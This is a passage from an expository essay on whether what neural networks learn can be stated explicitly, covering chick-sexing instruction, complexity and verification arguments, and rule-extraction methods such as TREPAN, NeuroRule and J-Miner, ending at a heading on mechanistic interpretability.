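Chick sexing is one of the best-known examples of a skill that was thought to be unteachable but turned out to be teachable. Hatcheries want to separate male from female chicks on the day they hatch, when the two look almost the same. After long practice, professional sexers can sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98 per cent accuracy, glancing at each chick's cloaca, the opening under the tail, for less than half a second.

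Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, observed and interviewed a man who had sexed some 55 million chicks over 50 years. They then wrote a short instruction explaining where to find one small structure and how to judge its shape. The chick is male if the structure bulges outwards and female if it is flat or hollow. They tested people with no experience on 18 photographs, including rare and difficult ones. These novices got 60.5 per cent right before reading the instruction and 84 per cent afterwards, which was comparable to a group of professionals on the same pictures. The novices also began to find the same pictures hard as the professionals did, and the picture-by-picture correlation between the two groups' results rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

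The instruction worked partly because this skill depends largely on looking in one place for one contrast. A soybean diagnosis could involve dozens of attributes and more than a dozen diseases, so no single sentence would have improved Jacobsen's rules as much as this one improved the novices' performance. It also helped that Biederman studied how people recognise shapes, so he had a vocabulary for the difference before he met the expert. Nyíri thought the sailor boy might lack such a vocabulary.

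Working from photographs left out much of the job of sorting live chicks, however. Someone else had already picked up each chick, opened its cloaca without injuring it and held it still for the camera, and the novices did not have to decide in half a second. The study tested only whether people could see the difference once they knew where to look.

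## Theoretical arguments about whether a complete statement can exist

Human experts who left out part of a skill could often describe more of it when given a better vocabulary, question or format. Several writers argue that no such improvement could be enough to make everything a neural network has learned explicit. Some hold that a complete statement cannot exist, and others that it would be too long to read or impossible to check.

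### Would a fully explained model be an expert system?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues by contradiction that whatever large language models (LLMs) can do beyond expert systems is exactly what nobody can write down as rules. Suppose someone could fully explain a language model, which Cheng takes to mean that some set of human-readable rules describes the model's behaviour on every input. Those rules would be equivalent to an expert system. But Cheng argues that forty years of experience have shown expert systems to be weaker than language models, so the rules cannot cover everything the model does.

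Cheng's argument uses "expert system" in two senses. Equating readable rules with an expert system requires the term to cover every program that could follow such rules, but Cheng's historical evidence concerns only the programs that people actually built, mostly by interviewing experts. The difference matters in the soybean case, where the induced rules had the same if-then form as the pathologists' rules and did far better. Before anyone ran the induction program, someone following Cheng's reasoning could have concluded, wrongly, that no such rules existed, since every rule set so far had done worse.

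A complete set of rules does exist in a trivial sense. If the digit reader takes only black-and-white images, it has 2^784 possible inputs, and a table with one rule for each ("if the image is exactly this, answer 4") describes it perfectly, though nobody could write or read that table. Cheng partly accepts this in discussing Cook Ding, the butcher in the ancient Chinese *Zhuangzi* whose knife always finds the gaps between the bones. Cheng writes that a thick enough manual could list every branch of the butcher's decisions in theory, though not in practice. A few paragraphs later, Cheng contradicts this by claiming that such a manual is impossible in principle, because the angle of the wrist, the width of the gap and the force of the cut all depend on one another continuously.

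The conclusion also goes further than the premises. Even if no set of rules captured a model completely, the rules might miss only one odd case in a million, and the missing part need not be the valuable part. Cheng sees a use for partial explanations, and advises developers to rely on limiting what a model is permitted to do rather than on training it to behave. That may be good advice, but it needs only the weaker premise that nobody can fully explain today's models.

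### Could a machine supply the explanation?

Cheng objects that if a more powerful model explained a smaller one, someone would then have to explain the more powerful model, and so on without end. But people can often check an explanation without understanding whoever produced it. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, along with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found the written proof almost unreadable. Within a month, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, she had studied it with colleagues and an AI model and was explaining it at a whiteboard. She didn't need to know how the proof was found. There is no equivalent of Lean for explanations of a network, but researchers can test them on new inputs.

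Cheng also argues that a model cannot explain itself, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently complex formal system from fully describing itself. The theorem is about what a system can prove. *Acceptable Complexity Measures of Theorems* (2009) states informally that some true mathematical statements are unprovable. More exactly, if a set of axioms is consistent, covers basic arithmetic and can be listed by a mechanical procedure, then some true statements about arithmetic cannot be proved from it. This does not prevent a system from describing itself. Gödel's own proof codes the system's formulas and proofs as numbers so that statements of arithmetic can describe them, and programmers have long written programs that print their own complete source code.

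A result about Turing machines (idealised computers that follow a fixed table of instructions) shows that some facts about a machine can be unprovable even when its description is complete. Some Turing machines with 230 internal states and two symbols eventually stop when started on a blank tape, and others run for ever. The length of the longest run among those that stop is the "busy beaver" number BB(230). Aaronson reports a proof by Elliot Glazer that the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle its value. If the axioms could settle whether each of these machines ever stops, they would settle the number too. So there is at least one machine for which they cannot, although its complete instructions fit in a table of 460 entries. The digit reader does not have this difficulty, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each image and then stops. Someone with unlimited time could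 answer any question about its answers by trying every image.

To get from Gödel to machine learning, Cheng cites an earlier version of a paper by Ma and Han (2024), *Complexity as Axiomatic Incompleteness*. Its main theorem concerns an abstract space of "interpreters", and the same framework yields 4, 11 and 26 as dimensions, which Ma and Han match to relativity and string theory. The paper's main text does not establish that a trained network lacks an explanation. Gödel's theorem does have consequences for learning theory. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) constructs, for a given set of axioms, a family of functions that a program can learn from examples if and only if the axioms are consistent. If they are consistent, the functions are learnable, but those axioms can't be used to prove it. This limits what people can prove about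 learning in general, but it doesn't prevent anyone from describing what a particular network has learned.

### Most functions have no short description

If a readable statement has to be short, there is a much better argument, and it needs only arithmetic. Consider functions that take ten yes/no inputs and give a yes/no answer. The inputs can combine in 2^10 = 1,024 ways, and a function can give either answer for each combination, so there are 2^1024 different functions. Now count the descriptions, written in binary. There is one of length zero, two of length one, four of length two, and so on. The number shorter than 100 bits is

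1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^99 = 2^100 − 1.

Each description specifies at most one function, so fewer than one function in 2^924, or about one in 10^278, has a description under 100 bits. A hundred bits is about 12 characters of ordinary text. Fewer than one function in 16 million has a description under 1,000 bits. Listing the answers to all 1,024 combinations takes 1,024 bits, so almost every function has no description much shorter than its full table.

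The count is the same in every language chosen before seeing the function, so no vocabulary can give most functions short descriptions. A new vocabulary can still make particular functions far easier to describe, as "x equals y" would have done for Bloomfield's points on a line. Similarly, the question "is the number of yeses odd?" completely describes one of the ten-input functions, while a decision tree that tests one input at a time would need 1,024 endings for it.

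A typical function has no short description even if some mistakes are allowed. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) bounds the chance that a fixed description agrees with a randomly chosen function on at least three quarters of the inputs. For functions of ten yes-or-no variables, the chance is below e^−128. Even with 2^100 descriptions available, the chance that any of them is this accurate is less than one in 10^25, so practically no function has a three-quarters-accurate description under 100 bits. Rao states the general result for explanations almost as long as the full table of answers, which is too strong, because copying 60 per cent of the answers and saying "no" to the rest is wrong on only about 20 per cent of the inputs for a typical function. The proof works for explanations up to about 18 per cent of the table's length.

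The functions that networks learn are not typical, however. If a learner sees a typical function's answers for 900 of the 1,024 combinations, it can still do no better than chance on the other 124, because the first 900 give no information about them. A network that does well on images it has never seen must have learned something with a good deal of regularity.

The digit reader's weights are themselves a short description by this standard. At 32 bits each, the 79,510 numbers take up about 2.5 million bits, or about a hundred pages of text, whereas the full table for black-and-white images would have about 10^236 lines. A language model with 200 billion weights of 16 bits each would fill some 130 million pages. The counting argument leaves open whether a network's function also has a one-page or thousand-page description. No general method can determine this, because Kolmogorov complexity,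 the length of the shortest program that computes a function, is uncomputable. A failed search for a short description therefore does not show that none exists.

### An explanation much simpler than the model must err somewhere

Rao's complexity gap theorem applies to every model. Let f be the model, g the explanation, and K(f) and K(g) their Kolmogorov complexities. If K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x. This is because if g agreed with f on every input, g's shortest program would also compute f, so f would have a program shorter than its shortest program, which is impossible.

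The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of K. It is easy to read too much into it, because it compares the explanation with the shortest program for the model, not with the weights. If a 10,000-bit program computed everything the digit reader does, a 10,000-bit explanation could be perfect, even though the weights take up 2.5 million bits.

The theorem also guarantees only that there will be at least one error. For example, a ten-input function might answer yes when the number of yeses among its inputs is odd, except for one combination of inputs where the answer is flipped. The explanation "odd means yes" is wrong on one input in 1,024, so its fidelity is 99.9 per cent, and naming the exception takes ten more bits and makes it exact. For a random function, every short explanation is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. The theorem holds in both cases, but only the second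 would be a problem for someone who wanted to use the explanation.

The theorem also does not show which inputs the errors occur on. Nearly all of the 2^784 possible black-and-white images look like static. An explanation might disagree with the digit reader on most of those and still agree on every digit that anyone ever writes. Another might disagree only on a smudged 7 on someone's cheque. Rao distinguishes the average error over inputs that occur in practice from the worst error on any input, and claims that a simpler explanation must have some of both. The claim about average error is false when the model and the explanation differ only on inputs that do not occur in practice. Rao also concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. The gap theorem alone does not support that conclusion, since one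 wrong answer in 2^784 would be negligible.

Rao also considers functions that change smoothly with their inputs. If the range of each of d inputs is divided into m slices, the possible inputs fall into m^d boxes, and a list with one answer per box will be accurate to within any chosen margin if the slices are thin enough. With 784 inputs and only two slices each, the list already has 2^784 entries, and Rao cites this growth as a reason why models with many inputs are hard to explain. But the calculation gives a length that is always sufficient, and some smooth functions have much shorter descriptions, such as the average darkness of 784 dots. Rao also gives a lower limit on the error for smooth functions in general. As stated, that limit would apply even to a function that always returns the same number, which a one-line program computes exactly.

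### Continuous networks and approximate rules

Cheng's deeper reason for thinking that rules must fail is that rules are discrete and networks are continuous. Cheng cites Smolensky (1988), *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, in support. Connectionism was research that modelled the mind with neural networks. Smolensky's claim was more careful than Cheng's. Many cognitive scientists then believed that experts and native speakers unconsciously follow rules expressed in the concepts they use in conscious thought. Smolensky rejected this partly because programs built that way seemed too brittle, and because turning expertise into rules had proved impractical in many fields.

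In Smolensky's alternative, the state of a skilled mind at any moment is a list of numbers that changes according to equations. A familiar concept is a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. Such a mind can be described completely and exactly in terms of units and connections, but a description in everyday concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise. One of his examples was a network that turned English verbs into the past tense. People would describe the task with words such as "go" and "went", while the network used a very large number of fine-grained sound features, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

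A made-up version of the digit reader shows how a rule can be nearly right. Suppose it has an upper-loop feature and a lower-loop feature, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and answers 8 when the two strengths add up to more than 1.2. The rule "it is an 8 if both loops are present", counting a loop as present above 0.5, would be right about most images. It would be wrong about an image with strengths 0.9 and 0.4, where the network answers 8 although one loop counts as absent. It would also be wrong about an image with strengths 0.55 and 0.55, where both loops count as present but the network does not answer 8. Adding the strengths and comparing the sum with 1.2 is an exact rule, and it is just as short.

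Continuity alone does not make a skill impossible to state in words. Polanyi's formula for balancing a bicycle covers infinitely many combinations of speed and tilt in less than a line. Smolensky pointed out that networks and ordinary digital computers can simulate each other. The symbols in a program that simulates a network stand for activations and weights, though, not for concepts such as "loop". Smolensky doubted that anyone could translate the whole program into such concepts without losing precision.

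This was a hypothesis, and Smolensky said his article was meant to formulate it, not prove it. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, defended the opposing view that thinking is the manipulation of structured symbols. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", as one would expect if the mind builds both thoughts from the same parts. Smolensky accepted that his hypothesis would be wrong if networks merely implemented symbolic programs that account for behaviour exactly. Only close examination of particular networks could settle that, and the answer may differ from one network to another.

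One rigorous result is close to what Cheng wanted. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) considers rules of the form "if the input is in this region, the output is in that region". It proves that, for networks built from the same kind of unit as the digit reader, no finite, consistent set of these rules can determine a network's function exactly unless the network always gives the same output. If the output varies, there is some small region of inputs where it changes at a constant rate and no rule starts or stops applying. One can then shift the network's response slightly inside that region without breaking any rule, so the rules fit at least two different functions.

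The result depends on the form of the rules. Take a network that outputs its single input unchanged. Rules such as "if the input is between 0.1 and 0.2, so is the output" never determine the output exactly, however many there are. The rule "the output equals the input" does, but Wurm's format excludes it because a rule's conclusion may not refer to the input. The proof also concerns numerical outputs, not labels. Each of the digit reader's 100 middle units is either on or off for a given image, which gives at most 2^100 (about 10^30) patterns. Within each pattern, straight boundaries separate the images that get one digit from those that get another. A finite set of rules about those boundaries would therefore determine every answer the digit reader gives, though it might be far too long to read.

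### How hard it is to check the rules

Suppose someone produces a short set of rules for a network, perhaps with one of the methods for extracting them. Wurm finds that verifying that the rules hold for the network on every input is co-NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class co-NP. A single counterexample refutes a rule and is quick to check once found, but confirming a rule requires establishing that no counterexample exists, and no known method can always do this quickly.

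Wurm proves this by turning logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle 3-SAT, one must make each of several variables true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied, where a clause has the form "A or not-B or C". Wurm builds a network in which one unit per clause reaches 1 when the input satisfies that clause. The output unit adds up the clause units and subtracts one less than the number of clauses, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is satisfied. The rule "for inputs between 0 and 1, the output stays below 1" then holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast method for checking rules on every network would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly. Wurm also shows that it is at least as hard to decide whether if-then rules are consistent with one another, or whether they determine the output for every input.

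These results assume that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but no quick general method for finding them. Most specialists believe this, but nobody has proved it. Fortnow (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, expects neither a person nor a machine to settle the question soon. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) relies on the same assumption to show that checking is hard even for networks with one middle layer and one output. Two results about finding small decision trees rely on essentially the same assumption. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard*, show that finding the smallest tree for a function is hard even for a program that can get the function's output on any input. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024)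 shows that finding a tree close to the smallest size is also hard.

Some sharper results rest on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, any method for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) used it to argue that existing methods for deciding whether a network ever gives a positive output were close to the best possible. Those methods take roughly N^((ℓ−1)d) steps, where N is the size of the network's description, ℓ the number of layers and d the number of inputs. If the hypothesis were true, no method could have an exponent that grew more slowly than (ℓ+d)². In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm for 3-SAT that refutes the hypothesis, so the argument for this limit no longer holds. As Fortnow pointed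 out, the consequences people drew from the hypothesis may still be true. The new algorithm is far too slow to bear on P ≠ NP, so Wurm's results stand.

Hardness of this kind concerns the worst case. A network built to encode a logic puzzle may be much harder to check than one trained on handwriting, and researchers can also accept a weaker guarantee. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), other researchers already use verification software to certify that a given circuit stays faithful when the input changes slightly. Sampling takes even less computation. If a set of rules agrees with the digit reader on all of 3,000 randomly drawn images, one can be 95 per cent confident that it disagrees on fewer than one in a thousand images drawn in the same way. But this gives no assurance about images chosen to find a disagreement.

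## Extracting rules from a network's behaviour

Rule extraction means building a readable set of rules, or a decision tree, that imitates a trained network. Researchers have worked on it since the late 1980s, longer than on any other way of making a network's skill explicit. It resembles Michie's plan for human experts but replaces the expert with a network, which can classify a million invented cases in the time a plant pathologist needs for one.

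Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed four criteria for judging extracted rules, and researchers were still using them when Zhou (2004) examined the field in *Rule Extraction*. Fidelity is how well the rules agree with the network. Accuracy is the share of new cases that the rules get right. Consistency is whether rules extracted after retraining the network classify new cases the same way as the original rules. Comprehensibility is usually measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions per rule, though these are only a rough guide to whether a person can follow the rules.

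### One unit, several descriptions

A single unit with three inputs, each either 0 or 1, outputs yes if their weighted sum is more than 3. If all three weights are 2, having one input on gives a sum of 2 and having two on gives 4, so the rule is "yes if at least two inputs are on". With weights of 2.1, 1.9 and 0.4, the first and second inputs together give 4.0, but the first and third give only 2.5, and the second and third 2.3. The rule is now "yes if the first and second are on", and the third input never matters. If the third weight rises to 1.0, the first and third together give 3.1 but the second and third only 2.9, so the rule becomes "yes if the first and at least one of the others are on". Each rule has a fidelity of 100 per cent, meaning that it matches the unit's output for every possible input.

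A unit with eleven inputs, each with a weight of 1, outputs yes when the total is more than 5.5, which means at least 6 of the inputs are on. Describing this with rules of the form "if this and this and this, then yes" takes one rule for every choice of six inputs out of eleven, or 462 rules with six conditions each. A decision tree that tests one input at a time needs 924 endings. If the rule can use counting, one sentence is enough. All three descriptions are perfectly faithful, so they are equal on the first criterion. Whether a person can read the rule depends on the vocabulary, as it did with Bloomfield's "x equals y".

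### Reading counting rules off the weights

Early methods mostly searched for rules that join conditions with "and". Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, explains why this search becomes computationally demanding. Each yes/no input can appear in a rule as a yes, appear as a no, or be absent, so n inputs allow 3^n possible rules, or about 3.5 billion for 20 inputs. The rule sets these searches produced were also often too large to understand.

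In 1993, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik published a method that looks for counting rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions". Craven describes its six steps, which are easiest to follow on one unit. Suppose a unit has six inputs with weights of 7.3, 6.9, 2.7, 2.5, 2.3 and 0.1, and answers yes when the weighted sum of its inputs is more than 4.5.

First, the method groups similar weights, repeatedly merging the closest groups until no two lie within a chosen distance. Here it might form three groups: 7.3 and 6.9; 2.7, 2.5 and 2.3; and 0.1 by itself. Second, it replaces each weight with its group's average, which gives 7.1 for two inputs and 2.5 for three. Third, it removes groups that make no difference. The sixth input adds at most 0.1, which never moves the total past 4.5, so the method removes its group. Fourth, it retrains the constants, such as the 4.5, to make up for these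 changes (suppose 4.5 stays the same). Fifth, it writes the unit as a sum: yes if 7.1 times the number of active inputs in the first group, plus 2.5 times the number in the second, is more than 4.5. Sixth, it replaces the sum with a rule that counts active inputs. One input from the first group is enough, and so are two from the second, so the rule is "at least one of the first two, or at least two of the next three".

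In a network with a middle layer, the method does this for every unit. The rules for the output then refer to the middle units, whose own rules refer to the inputs. This works if each unit behaves roughly like a switch, the weights fall into clumps, and the middle units stand for something a reader can understand. Towell and Shavlik designed the method for networks whose starting weights came from hand-written rules, where the weights tend to stay clumped. Craven extended it to ordinary networks by adding a penalty during training that pulls the weights into clumps.

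Craven tested this variant on predicting the stresses in English words and on recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. Fidelity was 91.5 per cent on stresses and 89.3 per cent on promoters. The rules were 83.0 and 88.9 per cent accurate, compared with 87.0 and 92.1 per cent for the networks. But the stress rules, about 17 of them on average, contained some 660 conditions in total, or nearly 40 each, which is probably too many for anyone to keep in their head.

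### Growing a tree from the network's answers

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, describes TREPAN, a program that runs a network on inputs and builds a decision tree from the outputs. Because TREPAN doesn't use the network's weights, it works on almost any kind of classifier.

To build a decision tree that imitates a network, TREPAN first replaces the labels on the training examples with the network's answers. The tree starts as a single leaf, which gives every input the same answer. At each step, TREPAN expands the leaf where another question could most improve the tree's fidelity to the network. It scores each leaf by multiplying the share of inputs that reach it by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A leaf that receives 40 per cent of inputs and matches the network on 95 per cent of them scores 0.4 × 0.05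 = 0.02. A leaf that receives 10 per cent and matches on 60 per cent scores 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so TREPAN expands it first.

The program then chooses a question. Ordinary tree-growing programs run short of examples at this stage, because every question splits the remaining examples into smaller groups. TREPAN generates more, so that it considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing. If the path to an ending requires a patient to be over 60 with no chest pain, the program makes up patients who fit, drawing their other details at random according to how common each value is in the training data, and gets the network's diagnosis for each. It finds the single yes/no question that best separates the network's answers, then tries to improve it by adding conditions one at a time, which can produce a counting question such as "at least 2 of these 3". An ending becomes final when the network gives almost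 every case there the same answer. In these experiments the tree could have no more than 15 questions.

Craven and Shavlik tried this on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters, finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. For comparison, they used Quinlan's program C4.5 to grow trees directly from the labelled data. The table gives percentages on test cases.

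| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Voting | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

On every task the tree grown from the network was more accurate than the tree grown from the data, although on promoters the difference could be due to chance. On protein coding it was also far smaller, with 10 questions on average against 155. So the trees grown from the data had missed something that a tree of the same kind could express, much as the pathologists' soybean rules had. This is good evidence that rule extraction can make part of a network's skill explicit. Craven and Shavlik did not check whether a doctor or biologist could use the trees. They counted questions and symbols because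 they found comprehensibility "problematic to measure".

A fidelity score can also mislead, because it counts every disagreement equally. Craven later applied TREPAN to a network that other researchers had trained to predict the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. The tree agreed with the network about the direction of the next day's change only about 80 per cent of the time, and adding questions to the tree barely helped. Yet over 216 test days, trading on the tree's predictions produced nearly the same profits and losses as trading on the network's. Craven explained that the network often predicted almost no change and that many of the disagreements fell on those days, while the tree had captured the larger predicted movements.

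### When fidelity and accuracy conflict

When a network makes a mistake, no rule can match both the network and the truth. On the heart-disease data, the tree disagreed with the network on 5.9 per cent of patients. Since there were only two possible diagnoses, either the tree or the network was right in each disagreement. The tree's overall accuracy was 2.7 points lower, so it was wrong where the network was right on 4.3 per cent of patients, and right where the network was wrong on 1.6 per cent. Copying the network on that 1.6 per cent would have raised the tree's fidelity but lowered its accuracy.

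Zhou argued that researchers were confusing two purposes. If they want an accurate and readable system, they should use the network as a teacher and ignore fidelity. To understand the network, they should instead ignore accuracy and be suspicious of rules that are more accurate than the network, because such rules cannot fully describe how it behaves. I think Zhou is clearly right. Fidelity is the criterion that matters for whether a network's own skill can be made explicit.

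In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) report that short rule sets taken from a network can generalise better than the network itself. They trained small networks, with middle layers of 32 and 16 units, on medical records on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. A program then kept a population of 100 rule sets and scored each by how often it agreed with the network. It made new rule sets from the higher-scoring ones by mixing their rules and randomly altering conditions, and repeated this for 200 generations. In one version, selection also favoured rule sets with fewer conditions, which cut the average number of conditions from between 39 and 197, depending on the data, to between 1.5 and 14.

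Kodavanti and colleagues tested generalisation by training the networks only on patients whose measurements fell in the middle 80, 90 or 95 per cent of the range, then testing them on patients with more extreme values. The short rule sets were more accurate than the network on these patients in seven of the nine comparisons. In one breast-cancer comparison the rules got 92.5 per cent right and the network 75.9 per cent, but on diabetes the two were never more than about one percentage point apart. For patients within the usual range, the network was more accurate in eight of the nine comparisons.

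The network probably deserves little credit for the rules' success on extreme patients. Kodavanti and colleagues also evolved short rule sets directly from the medical records, without a network, and these beat the network in seven of nine comparisons too. They even did slightly better than the extracted rules in five. The likelier explanation is that a rule with two or three conditions has little room to pick up accidents of the training data. The results also imply low fidelity in places. Rules that outscore the network by 16.6 points must disagree with it on at least 16.6 per cent of those patients, so as a description of what the network does with extreme patients they are rather poor. (Kodavanti and colleagues report accuracy but not fidelity.)

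They also tried extracting rules without the original records, by feeding the network random values for each measurement. The rules became less accurate on ordinary patients in all nine comparisons, by between 0.7 and 7.5 points. The researchers suggest that the network's answers are unreliable where it had few training examples, and that the rules copied those answers. TREPAN partly avoids this by making its invented cases resemble the training data, but its rules are then less informative about unusual inputs.

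### Rules that match exactly

TREPAN and NeuroRule check their rules on samples. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* describes a way to prove a rule instead. To prove "if the inputs lie in this range, the answer is safe", the method assumes that some input in the range gets the answer "unsafe" and works out, layer by layer in both directions, what values each unit could then have. If some unit has no possible value left, no such input exists and the rule holds. The method starts from a single example and widens the range for as long as the proof succeeds.

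Thrun applied this to a network with five middle units that predicted whether a robot arm would hit the table it stood on. Some of the rules were very general. One required only that the second joint's angle be at most 90.5 degrees and the third's at most 27.3, and covered 17.1 per cent of all arm positions. But the first ten rules covered 30.2 per cent on average, and 10,000 rules covered only 84.4 per cent. The boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, and each rule covers a box-shaped region, so the method needs ever smaller boxes to fill the gaps near the boundary.

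Thrun doubted that anyone would ever find compact, accurate rules for arbitrary networks, and wrote that "Neural networks are their own best description". The robot arm is not the best evidence for such a general claim. A short formula gives the height of a jointed arm's tip from the lengths of its segments and the sines of its angles, and the network had learned a fairly accurate version of it. Rules that could include sines might have described most of the network's behaviour in a line or two, leaving out its small errors.

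Skills that involve sequences need a different vocabulary. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries a set of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. A natural description for such a network is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a table giving the next state for each combination of current state and symbol. The hidden rules in Reber's experiments were of this kind. Giles and colleagues published a method for extracting automata from recurrent networks in 1992, and others followed. These methods divide the range of each state number into a few intervals and treat each combination of intervals as one state. They then run the network on strings and record which state leads to which. The version Craven describes starts with two intervals per number and uses more if the resulting automaton gets the training strings wrong.

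For example, suppose a recurrent network reads strings of 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s is odd. Its state is a single number, which stays near 0.1 after an even number of 1s and near 0.9 after an odd number. Cutting the range at 0.5 gives an automaton with two states and a table of four entries, in which a 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 switches it. The automaton works for strings of any length, whereas a decision tree needed 1,024 endings to do the same job for ten inputs. But it may not match the network on every string. If the network's state drifts a little with each symbol, it will cross 0.5 at the wrong moment on a long enough string, and the network will make an error that the automaton does not. Craven reported in 1996 that researchers had extracted accurate automata for simple languages but had not yet shown that the technique was useful on practical problems.

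Another option is to train a network that consists of logical formulas from the start. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, allows only weights of −1, 0 and 1, and clips each unit's total to the range from 0 to 1. Łukasiewicz logic uses degrees of truth between 0 and 1. It defines "x and y" as x + y − 1, with a minimum of 0, and "x or y" as x + y, with a maximum of 1. A unit that adds two inputs and a constant of −1 therefore computes "and" exactly, and with a constant of 0 it computes "or". Negative weights express "not". When every unit has one of these forms, the network can be read directly as a formula that matches it exactly, so there is no need to check the formula's fidelity.

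Not every unit with such weights has one of these forms. A unit that adds three yes/no inputs and a constant of −1 outputs yes when at least two inputs are on, which is neither "and" nor "or". Leandro tries to rewrite units like this as combinations of two-input units, and uses the closest combination if none is exact.

Such a network is difficult to train well, and exact readings have so far been possible only for networks that have not learned very much. Leandro's best example is MONK-3, an artificial puzzle that involves classifying figures by features such as body shape and jacket colour. One training run produced the formula "neither this body shape nor this jacket colour" (the printed version does not specify which), which was right on 97.2 per cent of test cases. But the average accuracy over ten runs was 71.4 per cent, and this was the only formula in all the experiments that needed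 no approximation. The best of the three training methods averaged 66.8 per cent on sorting mushrooms into two equally common classes. Leandro also presents a five-variable formula for heart disease that was right for 85.0 per cent of patients, but lists an accuracy of 60.0 per cent for all ten runs of the method that produced it, which is hard to reconcile.

### How large a network, and which tasks

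Most of these networks are tiny by current standards. The largest Craven studied were groups of twenty networks that jointly diagnosed faults in telephone lines, with about 10,800 weights per group. TREPAN's trees matched the groups' answers 89.3 per cent of the time. The digit reader has seven times as many weights as one of these groups, and a language model with 200 billion has about 18 million times as many. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 papers on the subject in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* and found that the methods mostly suited networks with few layers, and that most needed inputs that were already yes/no answers or named categories.

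Researchers have recently extracted rules from much larger networks by focusing on one narrow decision. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) further trained small language models to make a single kind of judgement, such as whether a text message is spam or a review is favourable. Their main models had 800 million weights and the largest had 4 billion. Their method translates the activations in a model's middle layers into words from its vocabulary. Each variable in a rule stands for one word. The variable "worse", for example, is on if that word ranks near the top anywhere in the message, even if the message doesn't contain it. The method picks the variables that best distinguish the model's two answers, gives each a positive or negative score, and adds up the scores to predict the answer. Across six yes/no tasks, rules with one variable matched the model on 76.7 per cent of new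 cases on average, and rules with 16 variables matched it on 88.8 per cent.

The rule is readable, but its variables are harder to understand. On five of the tasks, rules with 16 of these internal variables reached 91.6 per cent fidelity, while rules based on 32 words present in the text reached only 74.6 per cent. Much of the skill therefore lies in deciding whether "worse" applies to a message that never uses the word, and the model still has to make that decision. Gao and colleagues ran the rules without the original model, but they needed a second network, with 33 million weights, to supply the variables.

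They also checked the 281 test examples that the classifier got wrong, which matter most for Zhou's distinction. The rules gave the same answer as the classifier on 66.2 per cent of them. Rules that captured only the task would copy few of these mistakes, so these rules do reflect something particular to the classifier. But they matched it on 88.8 per cent of all cases, which suggests that a good part of the overall fidelity comes from both being right.

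Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, note that rules that imitate a model tend to become less faithful to it as it grows more complex, unless the rules also grow or cover only a small region of inputs. Their own experiments, on models of up to 7 billion weights, cover narrow tasks such as arithmetic. A language model proposes the rules' conditions, such as "first operand divisible by 3", which partly answers Bloomfield's question about who chooses the attributes. They then use the rules to help locate the parts of the network responsible for the behaviour the rules describe.

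The main obstacle to going further is probably the kind of output a model produces, not its size. All the rules in this section assign a label from a short list, such as safe or unsafe, or one of seven intents. A language model writing a reply chooses each piece of a word from many thousands of candidates, and each choice depends on all the text before it. None of these studies tries to extract rules for that, and it isn't obvious what the conditions in such rules would be.

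## Working out the algorithm inside a network

Rules extracted from a network can match its answers but describe a different procedure from the one it follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the actual procedure by studying the network's weights and activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes this work as a cycle in which researchers split the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. If the test fails, they revise the split or the guess and start again.

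Most of the tests are interventions. Researchers can erase a feature or copy activations from one run of a network into another. Suppose the digit reader is processing an 8, and someone replaces the strength of its upper-loop feature with the value it had for a 6. If the answer changes to 6, the network was using that feature to tell the two digits apart. If the answer stays the same, either the guess about the feature was wrong or the network also represents the information elsewhere.

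### Addition on a clock face

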